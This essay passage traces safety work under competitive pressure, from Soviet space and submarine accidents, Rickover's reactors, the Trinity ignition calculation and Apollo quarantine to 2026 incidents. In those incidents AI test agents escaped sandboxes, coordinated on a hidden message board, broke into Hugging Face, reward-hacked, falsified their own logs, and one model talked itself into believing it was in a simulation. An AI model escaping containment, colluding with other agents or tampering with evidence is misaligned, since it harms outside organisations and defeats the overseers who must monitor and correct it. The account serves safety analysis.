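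Charles's argument is stronger. NASA already had ample warning of the danger. A cosmonaut's death might have made a stronger impression than a burnt test rig, but the deaths of two divers might have done so too. Charles also points out that NASA knew why Soyuz crews had started wearing pressure suits, but still flew shuttle crews without them until the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

Oberg's other example is more persuasive. In March 1965 Alexei Leonov nearly died on the first spacewalk because he had trouble holding on and moving around outside his spacecraft. Soviet officials and cosmonauts publicly said the spacewalk had been easy. According to Oberg, NASA therefore underestimated the difficulty, and in 1966 it nearly lost an astronaut who ran into the same problems. The false report of success may have done more damage than silence would have, because it gave NASA a reason not to worry.

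### Fires and sinkings under water

Secrecy about submarines lasted longer. A contributor to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Families of Russian Sub Casualties Need Help* (2005) was still asking whether anyone had a fairly accurate account of the Soviet disasters. Its list begins with S-117, a diesel submarine that sank in the Sea of Japan in 1952, killing all 47 crew members. In 1956 a fire that started in the diesel compartment of another submarine, M-256, sank it in the Baltic and killed 35 to 40 men, depending on the source.

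Soviet submarines were still sinking thirty years later, including the nuclear submarine K-219, which sank in the Atlantic in October 1986. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, argues that the Soviet Navy's force was too small for the missions it was attempting. The US Navy's engineers had been similarly overstretched before the *Thresher* sank.

The loss of the *Thresher* had led to congressional hearings, but the sinking of K-219 attracted little attention and had few political consequences. According to EBSCO, the Soviet press carried only brief factual reports, and the Western press was focused on the friendly summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland. The Chernobyl explosion earlier that year had also been a much greater disaster.

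On 7 April 1989 a fire broke out aboard the *Komsomolets*, an advanced nuclear submarine that had been in the water for less than six years. The crew could not control the fire, and the submarine sank in 5,600 feet of water off northern Norway. Of the 69 people aboard, 42 died. Wallace (*Komsomolets*, 1992) describes the sinking as one of a series of accidents in the Soviet nuclear fleet and predicts that more will follow.

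These losses do not prove that the Soviet Navy learned nothing. An accident rate cannot be calculated from a list of accidents without knowing how many submarines were at sea and for how long. Fires are also weak evidence of whether the Soviet Navy had a program like SUBSAFE, which does not cover fire. Soviet engineers may have corrected faults after each accident, as they did with Soyuz, but it is not established that the Soviet Navy created a certification system comparable to SUBSAFE.

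The wreck of the *Komsomolets* did bring some openness. It held a nuclear reactor and at least two nuclear torpedoes, and Norwegians feared that plutonium would leak into the sea. Russian authorities sought an unprecedented amount of foreign scientific help, according to the CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. The submarine's designer asked for help from the countries whose ships he had designed it to hunt. But they wanted help measuring radiation and judging whether the wreck was stable, which would not show why the fire had started or why the crew could not put it out.

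Outsiders who asked broader questions still met resistance after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1995 Russia accused Alexander Nikitin of treason for his work on a report about radioactive contamination from its Northern Fleet, written for the environmental group Bellona. He spent 11 months in custody and was acquitted in 2000, after showing that all his information came from open sources. Three years later, Bellona (2003) was still asking the Defence Ministry to declassify information about submarine accidents.

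## Race-era safety work done before any disaster

When USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy held her reactor to much stricter standards than her sea-water pipes, and it had set those standards without a fatal reactor accident to prompt them. Two other groups did serious safety work during a race before anything had gone wrong. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project calculated whether an explosion could set fire to the air, and NASA built a quarantine laboratory in case astronauts brought living things back from the Moon. These cases disprove the claim that racers invest in safety only after a disaster. A weaker version might still hold if these groups stopped investing once safety became slow or expensive.

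### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, in 1948, seven years before the *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power. Admiral Bowman, who was running the office in 2003 as Rickover's third successor, described its methods to Congress that year in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. He was praising his own organisation, and some of the practices he described may be more recent than the 1950s, but he said that its structure and principles had hardly changed since Rickover's time.

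Rickover personally chose every member of his headquarters staff and every naval officer who entered the programme. From July 1949 he received a copy of each recommended action before his staff issued it. By 2003 a new engineer at headquarters took an introductory course of several months, then spent two weeks at a working training reactor, six months studying nuclear engineering and three weeks watching work at a shipyard. Many engineers stayed for their whole careers, so someone who helped design a component could still be responsible for it years later, when it was at sea.

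The designs leave room for mistakes. Naval reactors heat water under high pressure, and as the water gets hotter it becomes less dense and slows fewer of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The reactor's power therefore falls without anyone touching a control. Key systems have duplicate parts, and the equipment has to keep working after the shock of a nearby explosion. When engineers compare solutions, they first decide which ones are technically acceptable and only then look for one that fits the budget and the schedule. If they need more time or money, Bowman said, they ask for it. The shipyard that overhauled the *Thresher*, by contrast, inspected her pipe joints only as far as the schedule allowed.

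Naval Reactors has no large safety department. Rickover believed that responsibility could rest only with an individual, and that everyone should know who it was before anything went wrong. Bowman did keep a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that the rest of the staff were not getting used to dangers. Rickover may have needed a separate safety office less than SUBSAFE did because his posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed reactors, gave him authority over reactor research, design, construction and training. Nobody had comparable control over the rest of the submarine.

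By 2003, according to Bowman, the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident. The Soviet Navy was racing to build the same kind of vessel and had a much worse record. In July 1961 a reactor on its submarine K-19 lost cooling, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. The contrast makes it harder to argue that early naval reactors were inherently safe, though it cannot show which of Rickover's practices mattered most.

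If Rickover believed that a single reactor accident would end the programme, he was treating a survivable disaster as unrecoverable, at least for nuclear propulsion. That would suggest that racers take precautions early when they expect no second chance. But it is not established that he believed this. Bowman gave more ordinary reasons for caution: a ship may serve for more than 50 years, its reactor has to survive battle, and sailors' lives depend on it. He also mentioned that nuclear ships were welcome in more than 150 ports. An accident could easily have changed that, but it is only a guess that this worried Rickover.

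### What the reactor rules left out

Evidence from the *Thresher* inquiry complicates this success. The Navy approved the general use of leftover reactor heat only after the submarine sank. But U.S. Naval Institute researchers found testimony in which Rickover told the court that his office had already developed the procedure and acknowledged that the heat was enough to get a submarine to the surface.

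Rickover had also agreed to a setting that made a shutdown more likely. The pumps that circulated water through the reactor could run fast or slow. The fast setting let the boat accelerate sooner in an emergency, but it needed more electricity than the battery could supply. If the ship's steam-driven generators stopped, pumps on the fast setting stopped too and the reactor shut itself down, whereas slow pumps could have kept running on the battery. In April 1961, officers met hours before the *Thresher*'s first sea trials and decided to use the fast setting for deep dives. Rickover agreed and then went on the trials himself. The crew used the same setting on the fatal dive two years later. The researchers think the extra speed would have helped little in an emergency. The submarine force did not learn about the advantages of slow pumps until the court recommended them.

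Rickover's selectiveness also left nuclear submarines with too few experienced officers, according to testimony from Vice Admiral William Smedberg, the chief of naval personnel. Smedberg said Rickover had not accepted enough well-qualified men from diesel submarines, though he respected Rickover's reasons. The *Thresher*'s captain and second-in-command had been aboard for only three months, and neither had operated a deep-diving, high-performance submarine before. The submarine's reactor controls officer and electrical officer both missed the trials because of family emergencies. The crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated engine room leak in a drill at the pier, which would have been far too long at depth. The chief engineer asked for more drills, but his superiors refused.

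Rickover also paid attention to the safety of the submarine as a whole. He thought the original plan for the 1961 deep dive was unsafe and had it changed so that the crew took more time and tested equipment on the way down. In 1963 the new captain and his second-in-command planned a rapid two-hour dive, and no senior commander reviewed their plan.

Familiarity probably explains some of the difference in how the Navy treated the reactor and the pipes. A reactor at sea was new and frightening, while the Navy had used silver-brazed joints for decades. The Navy's safety work on the reactor matched the stakes and was not compromised to meet the schedule. But a crew at 1,300 feet also needed the reactor to keep running, and the Navy had thought much less about that.

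### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took his concern to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on nuclear fusion who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

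An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Joining light nuclei, called fusion, also releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made the nitrogen hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. The reaction could then spread around the Earth.

Two processes compete in air that hot. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. Each fusion adds heat. But the nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, which escapes without heating the next layer. The physicists compared the two rates in a ratio that they called the safety factor:

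$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{energy lost as radiation each second}}{\text{energy gained from fusion each second}}$$

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the surviving version of the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some accounts wrongly date it to six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 that was never published, and the wartime argument was probably similar to the 1946 one.

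Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, which gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is a unit for the chance of a nuclear reaction). Experiments that fired neutrons and other small particles at nitrogen had found values of at most about an eighth of a barn. The physicists also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy of the most energetic reaction they thought likely, and that all this energy stayed in the hot air.

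Even with these assumptions, the losses to radiation always exceeded the gains from fusion, according to their summary, which is quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 at slightly more than 10 MeV. Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the middle of an exploding atomic bomb.

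They then calculated the energy needed to heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region had to be wide enough to keep in the particles that fusion produced, so they considered a sphere of air with a radius of about 57 metres. It contains about $4 \times 10^{31}$ nuclei, each of which needs about 15 MeV to reach the dangerous temperature, so the nuclei alone would absorb $6 \times 10^{32}$ MeV. One kilogram of bomb material releases about $5 \times 10^{26}$ MeV if all of it splits, so a bomb would have to split more than a million kilograms and put all the energy into the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and only a small part of it split.

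In a region that large, some of the escaping radiation would also hit hot electrons and carry off part of their energy, cooling the air further. Physicists call this Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, who discovered it and was one of the people most worried about igniting the atmosphere.

The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they left open a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going. They also thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

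### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Compton, who had run the Chicago branch of the bomb project, and not from the calculation itself. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But in his own memoir, published three years earlier, Compton described a stricter condition, that the bomb must never be made without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea.

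Bethe did not think there had been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. He recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown it to be "incredibly impossible", and that this had settled the question.

Bethe's version fits the surviving calculation better. A safety factor above 1 means that ignition does not happen, however many bombs people explode, so it is not a probability. The remaining danger was that the physicists had overlooked a reaction or made a mistake, and nobody had a method for estimating how likely that was. Compton may have given Buck the figure to illustrate how much risk he would tolerate, or she may have misunderstood him. The figure should not be treated as the result of a wartime calculation.

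The physicists on the project decided themselves that the answer was good enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who later wrote a history of the subject, found no evidence that they had put the question to civilian leaders. Secrecy limited who could check their work, but an independent review would not have lost the United States the race, because Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test and Japan, which was still at war, was not close to building a bomb.

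Some of those who watched the test still had atmospheric ignition in mind. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. The flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior scientific administrator on the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from what they knew. He wanted to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he may have overstated the earlier doubt.

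Before an underwater atomic test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize that year, wrote to Bethe that even the best minds might fail to imagine what would happen in new territory. Better calculations could not fully answer this objection. Bridgman added that, to an outsider, the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "appears exceedingly weak". The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bridgman mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how lightly scientists had treated the question.

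The technical effort matched the stakes. The physicists took an untested danger seriously, chose assumptions that made it look worse, and admitted what they did not know. The decision process was much weaker, since a few people inside the project accepted a risk for everyone else. The case is also poor evidence about whether racers will make sacrifices for safety, because the calculation took a few physicists' time and, as far as is known, did not delay the bomb. Compton said he would have given up the race if the calculated risk had been too high, but the result did not require him to.

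### Castle Bravo

A later American test shows the limits of such calculations. On 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 5 or 6 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was about 15.

The designers had left out a reaction involving one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. They had counted on neutrons from the explosion to turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the heavier lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons broke it apart, producing more tritium and releasing more neutrons. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, and the Americans evacuated the islanders only after they had been exposed. It also fell on a Japanese fishing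 boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September.

Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half or three. That error is larger than the smallest safety factor in the ignition calculation, 1.6, but the two numbers measure different things. The designers were trying to predict the yield, so overlooking a reaction made their answer too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit. They assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they had reason to believe, which left room for some reactions they had missed. The factor of 1.6 also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air.

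Bravo is better evidence for Bridgman's general worry. Its designers had nine more years of experience than the Trinity physicists, yet they missed an important reaction in a fuel they had chosen themselves. They could correct their calculation afterwards. If the Trinity physicists had made a comparable mistake about whether the air could ignite, nobody would have been left to correct it, so our survival doesn't prove that they were careful enough.

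Later work supported the three physicists. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take to start a self-sustaining nuclear fire on Earth. They found that the atmosphere could not burn at all. The oceans could burn only if they contained about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The study came 33 years after the physicists had called for further work, and by then the Soviet Union had tested a 50-megaton bomb in the open air.

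### Quarantine for Moon microbes

NASA's lunar quarantine is a harder test because it needed money, equipment and time. In 1960, scientists advising the National Academy of Sciences warned that life might exist on other worlds and that samples from the Moon could contaminate Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan took up the warning in 1962. He thought dangerous lunar microbes were very unlikely, but feared they could multiply explosively in Earth's much more hospitable environment. Most scientists doubted there was any life on the Moon.

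Carter (2001) writes in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* that NASA paid little attention to the risk of lunar material contaminating the Earth until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing in 1963. In early 1964, NASA engineers were still proposing a clean room of only about 100 square feet, meant to protect the rocks from the Earth. That July, scientists and officials from several agencies met to discuss protecting the Earth from the rocks. *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (National Academies, 2002) reports that they decided lunar life could not be ruled out. They recommended that astronauts spend at least three weeks in strict isolation and that scientists study the samples behind "absolute biological barriers".

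By October 1965 NASA had plans for an 86,000-square-foot laboratory in Houston. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside, so that air would flow away from the rocks and keep them clean. Biologists wanted lower pressure, so that air would flow in and keep any microbes from escaping. The biologists won, but many geologists still considered the quarantine a waste of time.

In February 1966, a House subcommittee rejected the request for $9.1 million for the laboratory, according to the National Academies. NASA returned in March with better arguments. George Mueller, its head of human spaceflight, put the chance of bringing back something deadly at one in a hundred million. At a later hearing he said one in a billion, and he attributed both figures to biologists. No politician wanted to be blamed for a plague from the Moon, and in August Congress approved $8.1 million. Mueller admitted that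 NASA should have identified the need for the laboratory in 1961. That would have given it eight years to prepare instead of five.

NASA acted partly out of conscience and partly under legal pressure. The US Public Health Service could legally stop infectious people from entering the country, and in 1965 it threatened to use this power against the astronauts. In early 1966 the government set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which included health, agriculture and wildlife officials. In August 1967 the outside agencies agreed not to do anything that would affect the lunar programme unless every committee member, including NASA, approved. NASA could therefore block them, whereas an outside body with a veto over the mission might have been able to withstand pressure from the schedule. NASA could also depart from the quarantine plan if it thought that safety during the mission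 required it.

### The vent, the hatch and the deadline

The laboratory was not ready in 1968. A team led by the engineer John Hodge found 140 deficiencies that December. In a full rehearsal the following March, every laboratory in the building had at least one break in containment. In April, little more than three months before the launch, the committee's chairman, David Sencer, told NASA that the outside agencies could not certify the building without drastic changes. He listed 22 things to fix.

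The journey home was an even bigger problem. Apollo capsules landed in the ocean and drew in outside air through a vent while they floated. Any lunar dust inside could escape through the vent or the open hatch before the astronauts reached quarantine. According to the Deccan Herald, a NASA official wrote in 1965 that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule. The committee preferred to filter the vent and lift the capsule aboard a ship unopened.

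NASA's engineers objected that a filter would reduce the flow of air. They calculated that the cabin would become intolerably hot and fill with dangerous levels of carbon dioxide within 10 to 12 minutes. A capsule swinging from a crane could also injure or kill the crew. The engineers remembered that Gus Grissom, who had since died in the Apollo fire, nearly drowned in 1961 when his spacecraft sank after landing. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, refused to let the crew take the extra risk.

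With more time, the engineers might have solved some of these problems. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that the committee first raised the idea of a filter in 1966. In 1968 the committee asked for a version with an extra fan. NASA did not order a study of strengthening the capsule's lifting ring until April 1969. The committee considered asking for a delay to the first landing but decided against it, and it wanted a filter on the first mission only if fitting one would not delay the launch. Wolf Vishniac, the National Academy of Sciences' representative, complained that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we can not stop".

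| Problem | Stricter option considered | What NASA did on Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Air leaving the floating capsule | Fit a biological filter | Used no filter, but vacuumed up dust and filtered the cabin air on the way home |
| Getting the crew out | Lift the capsule onto the ship unopened | Opened the hatch at sea, put the crew in isolation suits and sprayed disinfectant |
| Testing the laboratory | Release a live but rarely fatal microbe, the cause of Q fever | Used no live microbe |
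| Certifying the laboratory | Check that staff had made the repairs | Accepted managers' signatures, the last of them less than 24 hours before splashdown |
| Lack of time | Delay the first landing | Kept to the schedule |

The committee itself opposed the Q fever test because a leak could have made much of Houston ill. But if it feared that the building might leak a known microbe, it had little reason to trust the building to contain an unknown one.

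### Would it have worked?

The capsule splashed down on 24 July 1969. The astronauts later found salt water inside their isolation suits, so the suits had probably leaked. In Houston, a photographic technician picked up a film magazine and got moon dust on his hand. The gloves fixed into the sealed cabinets tore, and a leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. Carter counts two breaks in containment, which sent six laboratory workers into quarantine. The historian Dagomar Degroot later searched the archives and found that 24 workers had been exposed in the weeks after the crew's return. NASA hid most of these failures from the public.

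In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, Degroot (2023) compares NASA's public assurances with its internal records. He concludes that the quarantine looked successful "only because it was not needed", and that any microbes in the lunar dust would probably have escaped. He also found that officials knew the system was unlikely to contain them and exaggerated its strength. Tests had been revealing critical faults in the sterilisers for almost a year, but because of the deadline there "had not been enough time to prepare them", as IFLScience quotes from his paper. Under the emergency plans, doctors would have moved a seriously ill astronaut to a hospital, even though his illness might have been the first sign of infection.

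An imperfect quarantine could still have been useful. The scientists who met in 1964 did not expect it to hold forever, but they hoped it would delay an escape until someone could develop a vaccine or another defence. Opening the capsule at sea could have defeated even that purpose, because a microbe able to live in the ocean would have faced no further barrier.

Christopher Kraft, NASA's best-known flight director, thought the whole programme was stupid and that NASA went along with it only for political reasons. He was right that NASA brought back no lunar life, but the decision looks different when judged by the odds Mueller gave Congress. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. If a lunar microbe would have killed all of them, a chance of one in a billion means 3.6 expected deaths, and one in a hundred million means 36. A 1 percent chance of losing the three astronauts during a hoist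 means 0.03 expected deaths. Even at the lower odds, keeping the capsule shut would have been worth the risk to the astronauts if it had removed only about a hundredth of the danger from microbes.

The calculation depends on Mueller's odds, which weren't based on measurements, and a microbe might have been harmful without killing everyone. But Slayton was responsible for three identifiable men, whom a bad lift could easily have killed, and nobody in the recovery team had the same responsibility for everyone else. Degroot thinks institutions tend to concentrate on likely, manageable dangers and play down remote ones that could destroy everything.

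NASA made a real investment in quarantine before any accident, but compromised it to keep to the schedule. Money was not the main obstacle, since the Public Health Service initially estimated that the whole quarantine programme would cost up to $50 million, about 0.2 percent of what Apollo cost. NASA was willing to spend money, train staff and inconvenience its astronauts, but it would not delay the Moon landing, and the committee that was supposed to protect the Earth did not ask for a delay.

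NASA let the next crew wear respirators instead of full isolation suits, and it ended quarantine for returning crews after Apollo 14. It is now designing a laboratory for samples from Mars, where life is more plausible, and says it is planning containment from the start. A paper published in the journal Ambio in May 2026 goes further and proposes building a quarantine facility on the Moon, according to EarthSky (2026), so that scientists could examine possible alien microbes before anyone brings them to Earth.

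## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

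Nobody died, and the companies could still investigate what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July break-in a "warning shot", a common term for a survivable AI incident that alerts people to a larger danger and might prompt them to act. The following months were the first test of whether frontier developers carry out reactive safety reform and how much delay they will accept for it.

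### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Sometimes a model scores well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. During training and testing, developers keep agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with little or no internet access.

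On 8 May an agent in training at OpenAI received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking a shared service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet use.

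A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the service. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service. Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way onto the internet, and they soon started a new board.

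BOAC had also put the Comet back into service after a long list of repairs that did not address the real cause. OpenAI's mistake was easier to avoid, because some of its staff had already seen what the agents were doing.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a separate alarm revealed that agents were taking over part of its research systems. It told the public the next day.

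### Impossible tasks

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with stronger safeguards.

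Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained the answer by cheating but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

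Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". A different agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead when another posted "GO".

OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade, and it already used automated monitors to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour during many of its training runs. It did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because by the time it made the estimate, the company had tuned its methods to look for this kind of behaviour.

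Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It learned from the break-in how well hundreds of agents could cooperate, but by the end of May it already knew that agents were leaving messages for one another and getting onto the internet.

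### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A week later it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

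These models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment because an outside company had left it connected by mistake. According to their instructions, they had no internet access. One of them, Mythos 5, worked out that publishing a particular software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and also took unauthorised actions there.

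Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. Boeing had similarly learned from the findings de Havilland published, while Soviet secrecy had prevented this kind of learning between the two space programmes.

Much of Anthropic's safety work began before July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several measures that cost it time:

- In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking.
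- In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for about a month.
- From early April it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use because of faults such as broken tasks or easy ways to cheat, and kept them out of training until they were fixed. The shipyard that overhauled the submarine *Thresher* had found a similar share of bad pipe joints, 13.8 percent, but stopped checking for more.

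This is another counterexample to the claim that racers invest in safety only after a disaster. But just as the Navy guarded its reactors better than its pipes, Anthropic had concentrated on training and its own staff's use of agents, and left a gap in the related area of testing. It monitored some risky tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of test records afterwards, and its checks were weakest on tests that outside companies ran.

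### What the companies stopped

The two developers interrupted different kinds of work, and most of the interruptions lasted weeks.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The service that ran sandboxes for training | From 20 July, with some work later resuming under tighter security |
| OpenAI | The research model behind most of the attack | From 25 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
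| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Some weeks, ending by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after a second incident | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

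Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports the shutdown of 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, still described the company as "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

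OpenAI's pause was only partly a reaction to the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August, also cites early tests suggesting that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release on 7 August because of those tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had held back a model for that reason before. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the delay was a precaution against harm that had not happened.

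OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters.

### Six days on site

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

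OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from then or later. The study's terms also excluded the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

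OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. METR also admitted that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, though they stood by their findings.

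Because the researchers had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, they relied on other AI agents to read them. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it.

The agents could also tamper with the evidence. They had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records METR examined contained small falsified passages, apparently written to test the technique. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the machines that held the message board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Investigators of the Comet and the *Thresher* had to work without some of the wreckage,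 but they did not have to check whether the machines they studied had forged evidence.

Even so, the investigators had much more evidence than a salvage crew. The agents had written more than 70,000 messages and files, often explaining their plans in plain words. Hugging Face had kept its own evidence, and the two companies linked their investigations by finding the same stolen passwords in both. Investigators could reconstruct the attack because the agents had left such a full record, which a more secretive system might not have left.

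### Compared with a court of inquiry

| Case | Who investigated | How far work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, after Elba | The airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board | Ten weeks |
| Comet, after Naples | A state laboratory, then a public court | Four years out of passenger service |
| USS *Thresher* | A Navy court, then Congress | Submarines sailed, but no deeper than 500 feet |
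| Apollo 1 | A board with six NASA members out of eight, then Congress | First crewed flight about 20 months late |
| Soyuz 1 | A state commission, in secret | 18 months between crewed flights |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood studying the agents' behaviour | Two weeks for its latest models, longer for the largest run |

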